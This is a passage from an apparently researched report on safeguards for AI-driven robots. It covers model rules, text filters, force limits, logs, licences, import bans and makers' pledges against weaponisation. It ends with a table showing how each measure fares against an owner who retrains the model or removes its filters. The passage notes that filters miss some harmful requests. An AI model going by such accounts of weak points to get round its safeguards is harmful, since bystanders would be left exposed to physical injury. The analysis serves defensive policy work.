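Researchers disagree about where to put safeguards. Some want to train the model to recognise harmful requests itself. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that such training leaves no barrier between a bad decision and the motors. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) favour several layers of safeguards. These include explicit rules for the model, training data about safety, and checks at several stages of the system, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

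The evidence favours combining several safeguards. Written rules alone have a modest effect. When Chang and colleagues reminded the twelve models that the people and animals in the images were living beings, refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6% and harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. The text filters that Karne and Balaji tested missed many harmful requests whose intent human readers recognised. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) proposes a separate system, RoboGuard, that works out safety rules for the situation and then produces a plan that obeys them.

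A force limit is simpler because it doesn't require anyone to judge the user's intent, but it also restricts useful work. Helping a patient out of bed, for example, takes enough force to hurt someone. In two case studies of robot motions that apply force to human body parts, *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) found that safeguards reduced both harmful and helpful behaviour.

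Logs can help investigators establish who gave an instruction or installed a new policy, though they don't stop an attack. They are useful against a dishonest owner only if a copy is kept where the owner can't edit it. Keeping that copy reduces privacy, since a home robot carries cameras and microphones through people's rooms.

### Licences and sales restrictions

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the publisher has to discover violations and take the violators to court. Many robotics projects don't use such licences. Open Robotics, which develops the widely used robot software ROS, opposes weaponised robots but releases its software under permissive licences. It wrote in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) that these licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit such uses of its technology.

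Governments can restrict sales instead. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, citing national security (Scripps News, 2026, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*). Unitree says its existing major products remain authorised for sale (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). The ban does not address misuse of American-made robots or robots already sold.

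### Makers' pledges against weapons

In an October 2022 open letter, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software for them, and not to support others who do. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) includes the full letter.

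The letter sets no penalty for breaking the promise. In it, the companies say they don't object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They also acknowledge that their commitment is not enough and ask for laws against misuse.

Rivals were free to continue. Arms manufacturers had fitted guns to robot dogs made by Ghost Robotics, which sold to the US and allied governments. Its chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, said the company would not dictate how those governments used the robots. By December 2022, a company in China had shown a machine-gun-carrying robot dog that a drone could drop into place, according to *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022).

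Unitree's record since signing is harder to judge. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) links the company's AS2-W robot to an armed version seen in military drills. The drills alone don't show that Unitree supplied or approved the weapon. If it did neither, they would show that a maker's promise does little to stop customers from arming its robots.

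In October 2026, Unitree presented its H2-X humanoid in security and rescue roles. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian,' sparking discussion on humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the demonstration included shielding a person from an attack and lifting the front of a car. An unarmed guard robot doesn't break the pledge, but a machine that strong could injure someone without using a weapon.

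International law doesn't yet fill the gap that the letter leaves for governments. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with plans to develop rules by 2028 but no firm commitment to limits (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### When the attacker owns the robot

Most of these measures protect an honest owner from someone else. They work much less well against the owner.

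| Measure | Against an outsider or a user | Against the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and integrity checks | Catch some tampering; no effect on harmful instructions | None, because the owner chooses the data |
| Refusals and instruction filters | Stop some harmful instructions | The owner can retrain the model or remove the filter |
| Force limit in the controller | Limits harm from any policy | Lasts only while the owner can't change the controller |
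| Weak motors and a light body | Limit harm from any policy | Last until the owner replaces the parts |
| Logs | Help investigators | Only copies outside the owner's control survive |
| Licence terms | Little effect | Give the publisher grounds to sue |
| Customer review and sales restrictions | Little effect | Can stop a purchase, but not resale or later misuse |

A maker can make modification harder by having the motor controller accept only signed software and keeping the force limit on a separate chip. These measures would stop many owners but probably not a well-funded group with its own engineers. They would also stop independent researchers and repairers from changing the controller, unless the maker gave them a key.
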